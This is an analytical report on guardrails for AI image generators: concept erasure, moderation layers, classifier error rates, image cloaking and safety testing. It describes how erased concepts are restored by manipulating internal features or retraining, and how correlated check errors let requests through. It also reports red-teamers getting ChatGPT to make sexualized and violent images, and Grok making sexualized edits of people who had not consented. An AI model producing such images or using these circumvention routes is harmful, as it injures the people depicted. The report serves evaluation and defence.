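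| Version of Z-Image | Sexual content: flagged | Sexual content: prompt-following | Seven categories: flagged | Seven categories: prompt-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 10.63% | 61.21 | 12.2% | 61.21 |
| ESD, adapted to Z-Image | 1.83% | 54.05 | 1.3% | 14.48 |
| Zheng and colleagues' method | 1.07% | 59.05 | 4.1% | 55.23 |

The adapted version of ESD has the lowest share of flagged images for the seven categories because it nearly ruined the model. The newer method did much less damage, but with it, too, the model followed prompts less well when there was more to erase. The type of concept probably matters as well as the number. When the researchers erased ten everyday objects from one copy of the model, including cats, bananas and umbrellas, none of the ten appeared in the test images and the prompt-following score stayed at 60.07.

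General quality scores can hide the damage that erasing one concept does to closely related ones. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures how much a model's pictures of other things change after the cartoon dog Snoopy is erased. With an earlier method, the change in FID terms was 5.72 for Mickey Mouse and 2.32 for ordinary dogs. The paper's own method reduced these scores to 4.43 and 1.95. When used to erase Snoopy and Mickey together, the new method preserved other concepts better than the earlier one but erased Mickey less completely.

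Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, describe this as a built-in tension: a strong edit tends to spill over into harmless prompts, while a cautious one leaves gaps. Their method changes only the text encoder, so that prompts for the unwanted concept produce nearly the same embeddings as matching safe prompts. They prove a limit on how often the concept can still appear:

rate for unsafe prompts ≤ rate for safe prompts + d/2

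Each rate is the share of prompts that lead to a picture of the concept. The last term, d/2, measures how well the best classifier of a certain family can still separate the two kinds of embedding. If no such classifier can separate them, the altered model draws the concept no more often for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. But the limit applies to the average over a given set of prompts, so an unusual wording could still produce a picture of the concept.

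### Removed or only hidden?

A model that no longer draws bicycles may have lost the ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when a prompt mentions bicycles. The difference matters a great deal to someone who has the weights and can look for another way to produce the same picture, but hardly at all to someone who can only type a prompt.

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examined six erasure methods and 13 concepts. For each concept, the researchers compared activity inside the original and altered models on paired prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks this activity into separate features, to find which cat-related features had weakened. They then restored a few dozen of these features to their original strengths while the altered model generated new scenes, without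 changing its weights or the prompts.

Bicycles reappeared in 81 to 100 percent of test images across the five methods tested. Nudity reappeared in 48 to 77 percent, compared with at most 6 percent when the researchers put back randomly chosen features. Monet's painting style never came back and Van Gogh's did so in at most 15 percent of images, but Seurat's returned in more than half with every method. These figures come from an automated detector and use whichever of two settings worked better in each case. Some of the images showed only a texture or part of the object.

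The results for bicycles and nudity suggest that erasure often hides a concept rather than removing it. But the researchers took the restored features from the original model, so those features may have supplied some of the missing knowledge. The researchers acknowledge this and claim only that the altered model still responds to such features. Monet's style did not return in their test, but it might in a different one.

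Other tests have a similar weakness. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) cites earlier research in which altered models had to fill in missing parts of a picture or finish a partly noised one. Many models showed traces of the removed concept, but the unfinished pictures may have contained clues to it. *AEGIS* (2026) points to a simpler cause of incomplete erasure, which is that a single term rarely covers a whole concept. Erasing one term for nudity can therefore leave information that the model associates with other terms.

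Further training can also bring back an erased concept. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to "erasure persistence", meaning whether the erasure lasts when someone later trains the model for another purpose. Such recovery is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't prove that the model had kept the concept. Further training also taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw Sprigatito, a character it had never seen. It would be better evidence if an altered model relearned the concept faster than a model that never knew it could learn it.

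The evidence so far suggests that erasure methods hide concepts rather than remove them, at least for nudity and common objects under the methods that Shi and colleagues tested. The question is still open for the newest methods. The best argument for real removal is that newer methods withstand deliberate attempts to get round them, as in Zheng and colleagues' results against optimized prompts. However, Shi and colleagues did not include that method in their audit, and resisting prompts is an easier test than resisting changes inside the model.

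### Why "unsafe" is not a single concept

Erasing "unsafe content" is a less well-defined task than erasing bicycles, because the term covers things as different as nudity, hate symbols and drug deals. Some methods still treat it as a single direction in embedding space and remove that direction from every prompt, typically while the model runs and without changing its weights.

*Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) tested the assumption behind such methods that unsafe content is a single concept. The researchers collected 30 terms for each of the seven categories that Zheng and colleagues erased, and compared where the terms lie in the text encoder's embedding space. The unsafe categories overlapped about as little as unrelated harmless ones, while groups of dog breeds, which share a concept, did overlap. Directions derived from six of the unsafe categories also transferred poorly to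 the seventh.

A developer could remove more directions to cover more categories, but this also affects permitted content. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate unsafe terms from ordinary ones, and it caught 94.5 percent of new unsafe terms. It wrongly flagged 3.4 percent of ordinary harmless terms, but 27.0 percent of harmless terms from related subjects such as combat sports, historical conflicts and medical emergencies. The more directions the researchers removed, the more they distorted such terms. A user who asks for a battle scene to use in a history lesson might get a poor picture instead of a refusal, and might not realize that a guardrail caused it.

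Park and colleagues propose a method that identifies which categories, if any, a prompt touches and makes only the corresponding changes. Their critique applies most directly to methods that remove a fixed set of directions from the text. Zheng and colleagues reduced all seven categories in one model without relying on a single direction, but the trade-off remained, since Z-Image became worse at following prompts.

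In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found that the yes-or-no detectors commonly used to grade safety often label meaningless noise as safe. A broken generator would therefore get an excellent safety score, much as the adapted version of ESD did on Z-Image.

They suggest using a vision-language model to give each image one of four grades: the unsafe content is fully present, the unsafe content is partly present, the image is safe and still matches the request, or the image is irrelevant to the request. They also split each broad category into parts, such as blood and weapons for violence, and give the generator a separate safe alternative for each part. Both teams were promoting their own methods, which benefit from these criticisms, but the ruined version of Z-Image is independent evidence that a yes-or-no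 score can mislead.

### What travels with open weights

Data filtering and concept erasure shape a model's weights, so their effects remain when a developer publishes those weights. Input and output checks and methods that steer the model during generation are not part of the weights. An open-weight developer who wants every user to have a guardrail must therefore build it into the weights.

A guardrail inside the model can stop people who use the model without modifying it, which may include many casual users, but it isn't reliable against people willing to train the model further. Zheng and colleagues exclude such training from their claims because it can in principle restore any filtered or erased concept. They also tested only text prompts, so their results don't show what happens when a user uploads a photo to edit.

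Further training of open models is already common. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technology behind AI-made non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It cites a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open-weight models on sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. Most were sexual and appeared to be meant for making NCII. After Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

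The generator is only one part of the map. Ding and colleagues identify 11 kinds of technology with five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, generative models, and the apps and websites that give people access to them.
- **Distribution:** the platforms where people post or send the images.
- **Discovery:** search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and online communities that help people find the tools.
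- **Infrastructure:** sites that host code and models, and services such as cloud hosting and sign-in.
- **Payment:** card companies and other payment processors.

Nudification apps and websites rely on other companies for hosting, sign-in and distribution. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 nudification websites and found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let users sign in with a Google account. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in minimal clothing. These apps had more than 705 million downloads worldwide, though that figure doesn't measure how often people used them to undress anyone.

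Better guardrails on ChatGPT or Gemini would therefore prevent abuse through those products but not through nudification apps. The apps generally don't disclose which model they run, so the benefit of better guardrails on open-weight models is also unclear. Ding and colleagues call for research into the links between apps and models, and into whether blocking one tool just sends its users to another.

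US state law mostly targets the people who make, request or share the images. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws, and only five explicitly targeted technology companies or tools. Two of those five dealt with platforms and websites rather than the software that makes the images. The count does not include Minnesota's later law against nudification technology.

Companies downstream of a model's developer can sometimes stop misuse that the developer can't. MrDeepFakes, a site with more than 650,000 users that hosted sexual deepfakes and advice on making them, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider it depended on cut it off.

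## Checks around the model

A company that hosts its own image generator can screen every request and every picture, and block users who repeatedly request prohibited images. OpenAI describes these layers in the system cards it publishes with its image models, in enough detail to follow how they changed from 2025 to 2026. OpenAI itself ran the tests reported in the cards.

### How each layer works

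The first check is usually the chat model's own decision to accept or refuse a request. Developers train the model on examples of requests to accept and to decline, and its decision can depend on the whole conversation. They also train it to be helpful, which can conflict with refusing requests it should decline. Rewording a request can change the outcome, as the Guardian found with Gemini.

OpenAI offers other developers a free classifier. For a text or an image, it returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Developers who disagree with the flags can use the scores to set their own rules.

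Small classifiers are fast but narrow. One that detects nudity won't read a slogan on a banner. A vision-language model can read the slogan and compare it with a written policy, but it may take from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds. That is a long delay for a social network that screens every upload. It matters less for an image generator, since even the faster of OpenAI's two newest models takes about six seconds to make a low-quality picture.

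This may be why OpenAI can use a "safety reasoning model" as its monitor. The same model checks both the input and the output.

Other reviews happen too late to keep an image from the user, but they can reveal a pattern across many requests that look harmless individually. For biological hazards, OpenAI combines automated and human review of conversations, uses the image monitor's findings as one signal, and suspends some accounts for continued misuse.

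### What changed between OpenAI's releases

When OpenAI moved image generation into ChatGPT, it built on its existing safety systems and on lessons from DALL·E and Sora, its video generator (OpenAI, 2025). The later cards also describe each set of safeguards as an extension of the one before. The table shows the main differences.

| Release | First screen on the request | Other safeguards described |
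|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o image generation, March 2025 | The chat model's own refusal | Text and image classifiers on inputs and outputs |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | Separate safety classifiers | A thinking mode that steers bad requests towards safe pictures; a policy on biological hazards |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, September 2026 | Language models that check the request against policy | Joint analysis of the uploaded photo and the instruction; a monitor trained to consider the intent behind a prompt |

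Moving from classifiers to language models at the first screen could make the rules easier to change. A classifier learns its categories from labelled examples, so a new rule usually requires new training, whereas a language model can often apply a rewritten policy immediately. It is less clear whether the change also made the product safer, because in OpenAI's own tests the 2.5 models did not show users significantly fewer unsafe images than 2.0 did.

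The policy on biological hazards came from a test described in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0. A bioweapons expert reviewed images such as infographics and found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice make something dangerous. To block such an image, the monitor has to interpret its text and diagrams. OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images of this kind and reports that it did about as well as the company's comparable checks on text.

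OpenAI used to judge its safeguards by whether an image matched a category in a list of harms. It now puts more weight on whether the image could do real harm. This is probably a better test, but it makes scores harder to compare across releases, because the same image might count as a violation under the old test but not the new one.

ChatGPT Images 2.6 followed in November 2026. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a card for it that covers the model's capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and tools for tracing images.

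Google has published an image classifier that other developers can use. *ShieldGemma 2*, a 2025 paper, describes the classifier, which is built on Gemma 3, one of the company's open-weight models. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* limits the harms it covers to dangerous, sexually explicit and violent content, in English only. A business that runs an open-weight generator could use the classifier to check inputs or outputs. The classifier's documentation does not show which checks Gemini's own image tool runs.

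xAI, now part of SpaceX, is harder to compare with either. The measures that X announced for Grok in January 2026 named an outcome, which was that the Grok account would stop editing real people into revealing clothing. Outsiders can test whether that holds, but a promised outcome doesn't tell them which layer should prevent the edit or how often the company expects it to fail.

### Uploads, bans and reports to authorities

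The oldest tool for checking uploaded photos is hash matching. Software reduces a picture to a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known CSAM. Matches are reliable, but the method can find only catalogued material, so a provider needs a classifier to detect newly generated images.

OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes both tools. The company used hashes from its own child safety team and the nonprofit Thorn, along with Thorn's classifier for new material. Human experts reviewed content only after a classifier had flagged it. The child safety team reported both uploads of CSAM and requests for it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub, and immediately banned the accounts.

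Many people reach OpenAI's generator through another company's app, where OpenAI may not control the user's account. In those cases OpenAI notifies the app's developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the developer. A separate team looks for banned people who return with new accounts.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a milder response. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people towards help. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when someone tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT shows a warning, and OpenAI removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities.

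OpenAI released a new CSAM classifier at the same time, free to organizations that it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) says that one condition of approval is being able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST has an interest in this condition because it develops Coop, a free tool that does both. The condition is still sensible, because a classifier can flag images incorrectly.

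For images of adults, the Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove NCII on request but doesn't require anyone to report it to a body like NCMEC. A provider that catches a user making such images can block the images and close the account, and the person in the photo may never find out.

### Thresholds and base rates

Suppose a nudity classifier gives a holiday photo a score of 0.35, a swimwear advertisement 0.62 and an explicit picture 0.97. A threshold of 0.5 allows the holiday photo but blocks the other two. A threshold of 0.8 allows the advertisement, but it would also allow an explicit picture that scored 0.7. No threshold prevents both kinds of error unless every explicit picture scores higher than every non-explicit one.

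The right threshold depends on the use. A children's drawing app can accept many more wrongful refusals than a medical illustrator can. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) criticizes classifiers that return only "safe" or "unsafe" because their users can't adjust the threshold.

Recall is the share of prohibited items that a check flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A check can have excellent recall but poor precision if prohibited items are rare.

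Take a check that catches 95 percent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is prohibited. These are invented numbers, chosen to show the arithmetic. Out of a million requests:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |

The check flags 10,940 requests and is right about 950 of them, so its precision is 8.7 percent. More than nine in ten flags fall on people who did nothing wrong. In general:

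precision = p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of requests that are prohibited (the base rate), r is recall and f is the share of permitted requests that the check flags. Reducing f to 0.1 percent would raise precision to 49 percent. If 1 in 100,000 requests were prohibited, only one in a thousand of the original check's flags would be correct.

OpenAI's users make roughly 4 billion images a week. With that many requests, the rates in the table would produce 200,000 misses and 40 million wrongful flags a week. OpenAI's actual rates may be very different, but even a very good check makes many mistakes of both kinds at this scale.

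The consequences of a flag matter as much as how often flags are wrong. A user whose birthday card is wrongly blocked can try again, but a wrongful report to the authorities could do serious damage. A company can let software block images with moderately high scores, but ban or report users only after a person has confirmed the case.

Better precision also means those reviewers have fewer images to check. In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that its new CSAM classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Each flag would then be about 1.9 times as likely to be right, which fits the company's statement that the likelihood roughly doubled. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools also protect investigators from the mental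 health risks of viewing large amounts of abusive material.

Early users of the classifier reported quite different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of its high-confidence flags as new CSAM, according to Newsroom America. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only high-confidence flags, a ban is a different test from a reviewer's confirmation, and the two companies may have had very different shares of abusive images.

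The same company can set its checks differently in different products. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained that the output check had blocked a picture of an exercise show with clothed hosts as "sexual". The developer had selected the "low" moderation setting and reported that the same request always worked in ChatGPT. One complaint isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but the error message showed that the output check had blocked the picture, which would help anyone trying to count wrongful refusals by layer.

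### When layers share their mistakes

Adding checks can greatly reduce misses, but only if the checks fail on different requests. Suppose three checks each miss 10 percent of prohibited requests. Out of 1,000 such requests, the first misses 100. If the errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those and the third misses 1, so 0.1 percent get through.

However, the 100 requests that passed the first check may be unusually hard to recognize. If the second and third checks each miss half of what reaches them, 50 requests pass the second and 25 pass the third. The combined miss rate is then 2.5 percent, 25 times the 0.1 percent expected if the checks failed independently. Testing each check alone would not reveal the problem, because each could still miss only 10 percent.

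More layers also mean more wrongful refusals. If each check wrongly blocks 2 percent of permitted requests, again independently, the share that fails somewhere is:

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 percent

Shared mistakes help here, because if all three checks block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 2 percent. A provider would ideally want checks that miss different prohibited requests but block the same permitted ones, and there is no obvious way to arrange that.

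In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in standard mode, the image-side check missed 12.7 percent of the 685 violating images and the prompt-side check missed 22.8 percent. If their errors had been independent, about 20 images (2.9 percent) would have got past both checks, but 27 (3.9 percent) did. The prompt-side check caught 77 percent of all the violations but only 69 percent of those that the image-side check missed.

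In thinking mode the two checks' errors were even closer to independent. Both checks missed 58 of the 464 violations, compared with about 56 expected if their errors were independent. The prompt-side check missed 54 percent of the violations that the image-side check had missed, close to the 52 percent it missed overall, so those misses came mostly from its general weakness in this mode rather than from mistakes that the two checks shared.

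This is encouraging, but the test probably makes the checks look somewhat more independent than they are. An automated grader decided which images were violations, so an image that the grader and both checks missed would not appear in the figures. The test also used a fixed set of prompts, while a determined user learns from each refusal and looks for requests that pass every layer.

Checks are most likely to be independent when they use different evidence. The prompt-side check examines the request for signs of misuse and the image-side check examines the result, so an innocent-sounding prompt that produces a nude can pass the first and fail the second. Using different training data and different developers should also help. Using one model for several checks makes them less independent, and OpenAI uses the same safety reasoning model to examine both the generator's inputs and its outputs.

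Adding more checks does not help when none of them has the information that decides the case, such as whether the person shown consented, or when the policy itself has a gap. If the rules allow the removal of a hijab, every check that enforces those rules will allow it.

Many companies could also miss the same image if they use the same classifier. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercial classifiers exist for detecting new CSAM, and Thorn and Google supply the overwhelming majority of the third-party tools that platforms disclose.

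Such misses may also affect some groups of children more than others. The model card for OpenAI's new classifier reports results by race, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out a large gap. The main signal caught about 61.3 percent of the CSAM images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups, so it missed images of Black children 2.5 to 4 times as often in the test. A second classifier trained on similar data might well have the same weakness and add little protection for these children.

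Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing the figures and note that it is impossible to know whether competitors do better, because they don't publish such cards. They also question the categories themselves, since US racial labels don't measure how a person looks.

Bans add a different kind of protection by limiting how many times someone can try. If each attempt has a 2.5 percent chance of getting through, a user who makes 100 attempts has a 92 percent chance of at least one success. If the provider closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to 12 percent. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they rarely are, and a banned user may open another account. Still, most failed attempts leave a record that the provider can act on.

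### Protecting the photo itself

None of these layers runs when someone edits a photo with an open-weight model on their own computer. The person in the photo can try to protect it before posting. One approach, image cloaking, makes small changes to the pixels that disrupt editing software while leaving the photo looking much the same to people.

In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) developed a cloak for two open-weight editing models, FLUX.2 and FIBO-Edit. As these models generate a new picture, they repeatedly use information from the uploaded photo through a mechanism called attention. For each part of the new picture, the network gives a weight to each part of the photo and takes in information in proportion to those weights. Copying a face requires high weights on the right parts of the photo.

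The cloak makes the weights less selective. The method measures how spread out they are with entropy:

H = −Σ A log A

A is one attention weight, and the sum runs over all the weights between the photo and the new picture. If a part of the new picture puts all its weight on one place in the photo, its entropy is 0. If it spreads the weight evenly over 100 places, its entropy is about 4.6, using natural logarithms. Software adjusts the photo's pixels in 100 small steps to raise the entropy. The version for FLUX.2 changes no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner doesn't need to guess what edit someone will request.

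The researchers tested the cloak on 300 AI-generated photos, with edits divided equally among ordinary changes, defamatory scenes and graphic violence. An automated judge counted an edit as a success only if it followed the instruction and kept the person or scene convincing. The cloak cut the success rate from 81 to 3.3 percent on FLUX.2 and from 58 to 10 percent on FIBO-Edit, which needed a stronger cloak. Human raters also found large reductions on both models.

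A cloak made for one version of FLUX.2 worked on four others, including a smaller model, where at most 6 percent of edits succeeded. This matters because people often run modified copies. The researchers could also protect one photo against both editors at once, again with a stronger cloak.

Ordinary image processing is a much bigger problem. Cropping a photo or saving it as a compressed JPEG can substantially weaken the basic cloak. The researchers made a sturdier version by optimizing it on randomly cropped, resized, rotated and compressed copies. Without any processing, edits of photos with the sturdier cloak succeeded 3 percent as often as edits of unprotected photos. After compression and resizing, which the team used to imitate what social media sites do to uploads, they succeeded 55 percent as often. The cloak held up even less well against software designed to remove such changes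 from a picture.

For someone who wants to post photos online, the 55 percent figure is therefore more relevant than the 3.3 percent one. The tests also didn't include sexual edits as a category, so they are only indirect evidence about NCII. And the method needs access to the editing model's weights, which the owner of a photo has for FLUX.2 but not for the models behind ChatGPT or Grok.

Other researchers have tried to make hosted services part of the defence. Grebe and colleagues cite one method that alters a photo so that a service's existing moderation blocks it, and others in which the provider trains its model to recognize protected photos. These methods also depend on the provider, so someone running an unrestricted model can ignore them. A cloak travels with the photo, but it can't protect copies already online, and it has no effect on a model that can draw the person from a text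 prompt alone.

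## What reliability means and how it is tested

An image generator is reliable if it blocks prohibited images and allows permitted ones. Three fractions measure how well it does this, and one can rise while another falls. A company's claim that its system is "99 percent safe" therefore means little until the company says which fraction it measured.

| Measure | Fraction | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
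| Miss rate | Prohibited requests that end in a prohibited image ÷ all prohibited requests | If someone asks for a prohibited image, how likely are they to get one? |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Permitted requests that the system blocks ÷ all permitted requests | How often does the system turn away a legitimate request? |
| Prevalence | Prohibited images ÷ all images the system produces | How much of the output is prohibited? |

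The miss rate measures how well the guardrails work, while prevalence also depends on how many prohibited requests users make. For example, two products might each receive a million requests. Users of the first make 10 prohibited requests and get 1 prohibited image, a miss rate of 10 percent. Users of the second make 10,000 prohibited requests and get 100 prohibited images, a miss rate of 1 percent. The second product has much better guardrails, but it produces 100 times as many prohibited images.

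Prevalence also includes accidents, such as nudity in response to an innocent request for a beach scene. The expected number of prohibited images per request is:

p × m + (1 − p) × a

Here p is the share of requests that ask for something prohibited, m is the miss rate, and a is the share of permitted requests that produce a prohibited image. If p is 1 in 1,000 and m is 2 percent, prohibited images from 1 in 50,000 permitted requests would double the total number of prohibited images. A tester who sends only prohibited requests never sees these cases.

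Even a low prevalence of prohibited images means many of them on a large service. At 1 in 10,000, a service that makes ten million images a day produces 1,000 prohibited ones. OpenAI says its users create more than half a billion images a day, so the same prevalence would mean about 57,000 prohibited images a day.

A rate also needs a stated mix of requests, a product version and a date. The mix matters because no system handles every kind of request equally well. An agency whose staff mostly want maps and diagrams learns little from a rate based on celebrity deepfakes, which is a good reason for agencies to run their own tests. The version matters because a company can offer the same generator through several products with different checks. After X announced curbs on Grok in January 2026, Reuters found that Grok's public account on X no longer produced sexualized images in the same volume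 but that the Grok chatbot still made them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The date matters because a provider can change a threshold or policy overnight without renaming the product.

### Fixed benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests that anyone can run on any model. Because the requests stay the same, a developer can see whether a new release does better than the last one. If the set includes permitted requests that come close to breaking a rule, like *InGuard*'s request for a round blue robot animal, it can also measure wrongful refusals.

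Fixed sets of test prompts become less informative over time because developers may train on them, either deliberately or because the prompts turn up in data collected from the web. The model may then refuse the exact requests in the benchmark but still grant close variants. Many benchmarks also contain only text prompts, so they don't test how a system handles edits to uploaded photos.

The same test can produce different results when different teams run it, as happened with the erasure method ESD. So benchmark scores are most useful for comparing systems that one team tested in the same way.

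### Red teaming

Red teamers look for requests that get past the guardrails, adjusting their approach after each refusal as a determined user would. Mindgard, a British AI security startup, got ChatGPT to produce sexualized images and scenes of graphic violence, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. OpenAI said it had taken action after the BBC contacted it about the finding.

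A result like Mindgard's proves that the guardrails had a gap and gives the developer something specific to fix. It doesn't provide a miss rate, because red teamers concentrate on attacks that work. Software can try far more requests than people can and count how many succeed, but the resulting rate applies only to that program and the system it attacked. A better program might succeed more often against the same system.

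Red teaming that finds no gap cannot prove that none exists because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, a tester would have to try every possible prompt with every possible starting noise. They suggest estimating how long a particular attacker would need to succeed, including any time spent retraining the model, and comparing that with a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years.

Developers can also turn red teamers' discoveries into a fixed test and rerun it before each release. OpenAI's 2025 tests of image generation in ChatGPT drew their prompts from three sources, including manual red teaming by outsiders. Such a test has the same weakness as any other fixed set of prompts, but its prompts start from requests that a person thought might get past the guardrails.

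### OpenAI's tests before release

A developer can measure what outsiders can't, such as what the model generated in images that a check later blocked. OpenAI's two detailed system cards from 2026 show how much this access adds and how hard the results are to compare.

In OpenAI's April test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, 27 violations got past both checks in standard mode, or 0.87 percent of the 3,112 images. Allowing for chance, the rate for such deliberately difficult prompts was probably between 0.6 and 1.3 percent. Thinking mode produced so few violations that OpenAI ran the same prompts again, for 6,944 images in all. This gave it more violations to count but added no new prompts.

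The September test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 covered its two models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. OpenAI sorted the outcomes into three groups: the model produced a safe image, the safeguards blocked the request, or an unsafe image would have reached the user. The table shows all three outcomes for Sunburst, but only the unsafe-image outcome for the other models.

| Type of prompt | Sunburst: safe picture | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: unsafe image shown | Flare: unsafe image shown | Images 2.0: unsafe image shown |
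|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
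| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Sunburst would have scored 0.52 percent if OpenAI had used only sexual prompts, and 2.86 percent if it had used only wrongdoing prompts.

The low rate of unsafe images for sexual prompts comes almost entirely from blocking, since only about a tenth of these prompts ended in a safe picture. Of the rest, about 1 in 170 led to an unsafe image. Among the wrongdoing prompts that did not end in a safe picture, more than 1 in 5 led to an unsafe image. The safeguards seem to recognize sexual content much more dependably than images that help someone commit a crime, perhaps because nudity is easier to detect.

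Sunburst's overall rate is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits experiments that give two models the same prompts. The test ignores prompts on which both models had the same result and checks whether the rest favour one model more than chance would explain. None of the differences in unsafe images shown, including the apparent worsening on wrongdoing prompts, met the usual threshold, which is a probability below 5 percent that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

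Images 2.0 scored 0.87 percent in April and 1.64 percent in September. The September percentages are consistent with a set of 3,112 prompts, the same number as in April, which would mean Images 2.0 produced 51 unsafe images instead of 27. If the set was that size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader, the safeguards or what it counts as unsafe. Someone who compared April's 0.87 percent for Images 2.0 with September's 1.09 percent for Sunburst would wrongly conclude that Sunburst, the newer model, was worse.

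Neither of these cards gives a wrongful refusal rate, although OpenAI measured refusals of legitimate requests in 2025. Every prompt in the 2026 tests was meant to produce a violation, so a system that refused every request would have scored perfectly.

### When software grades the images

Grading thousands of test images is tedious for people, and many of the images are unpleasant, so developers use an automated grader. In April, OpenAI had its grader judge each image ten times with high reasoning effort and used the consensus. The consensus removes some random mistakes, but if the grader misinterprets the policy, it will probably make the same mistake all ten times.

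When violations are rare, a grader's false alarms can swamp them. If the true rate of unsafe images is t, the grader catches a share s of them and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe images, the measured rate is:

measured rate = t × s + (1 − t) × f

If 30 of 3,000 images, or 1 percent, are unsafe, a grader that catches 90 percent of them flags 27. If it also flags 1 percent of the safe images, it adds about 30 false alarms, and the measured rate is 1.9 percent, almost double the true one. Without those false alarms, the measured rate would be 0.9 percent. Small changes to a grader could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between OpenAI's two scores for Images 2.0.

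The grader's false alarms especially distort the count of undetected violations. If the grader wrongly labels a harmless picture as a violation, the product's own checks will usually allow it, as they should, and the test will record a miss. Errors in the other direction hide real misses, so OpenAI's figures could be too high or too low overall.

Evaluators can correct the measured rate for the automated grader's errors by having people grade a random sample of the images, including some that the grader called safe. Neither card reports a comparison with human grades. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may contain errors and that the number of prompts varies between categories, which affects the precision of the results.

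### The Reuters test of Grok

Outsiders usually can't see which check stopped a request or what the model generated before a check blocked it, but they can send chosen requests and record the results. Reuters did this with Grok in January 2026, and its counts are detailed enough to show what a small test can establish.

Nine reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked the Grok chatbot to put the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it that these were friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to the edits. This design was clever because a guardrail normally has no information about consent, and these requests provided it.

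Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualized images in response to 45 of 55 requests, or 82 percent. Between 27 and 28 January it did so for 29 of 43, or 67 percent. The reporters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, all of which declined to produce any images.

To see how far chance could have moved these results, treat each batch as a random sample from all the similar requests that the reporters might have made. A standard 95 percent interval, the Wilson interval, is:

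[k + z²/2n ± z√(k(1 − k)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here k is the share of requests that succeeded, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. This method produces a range that contains the true rate about 95 percent of the time.

| Batch | Requests | Sexualized images | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% | 70–90% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% | 53–80% |

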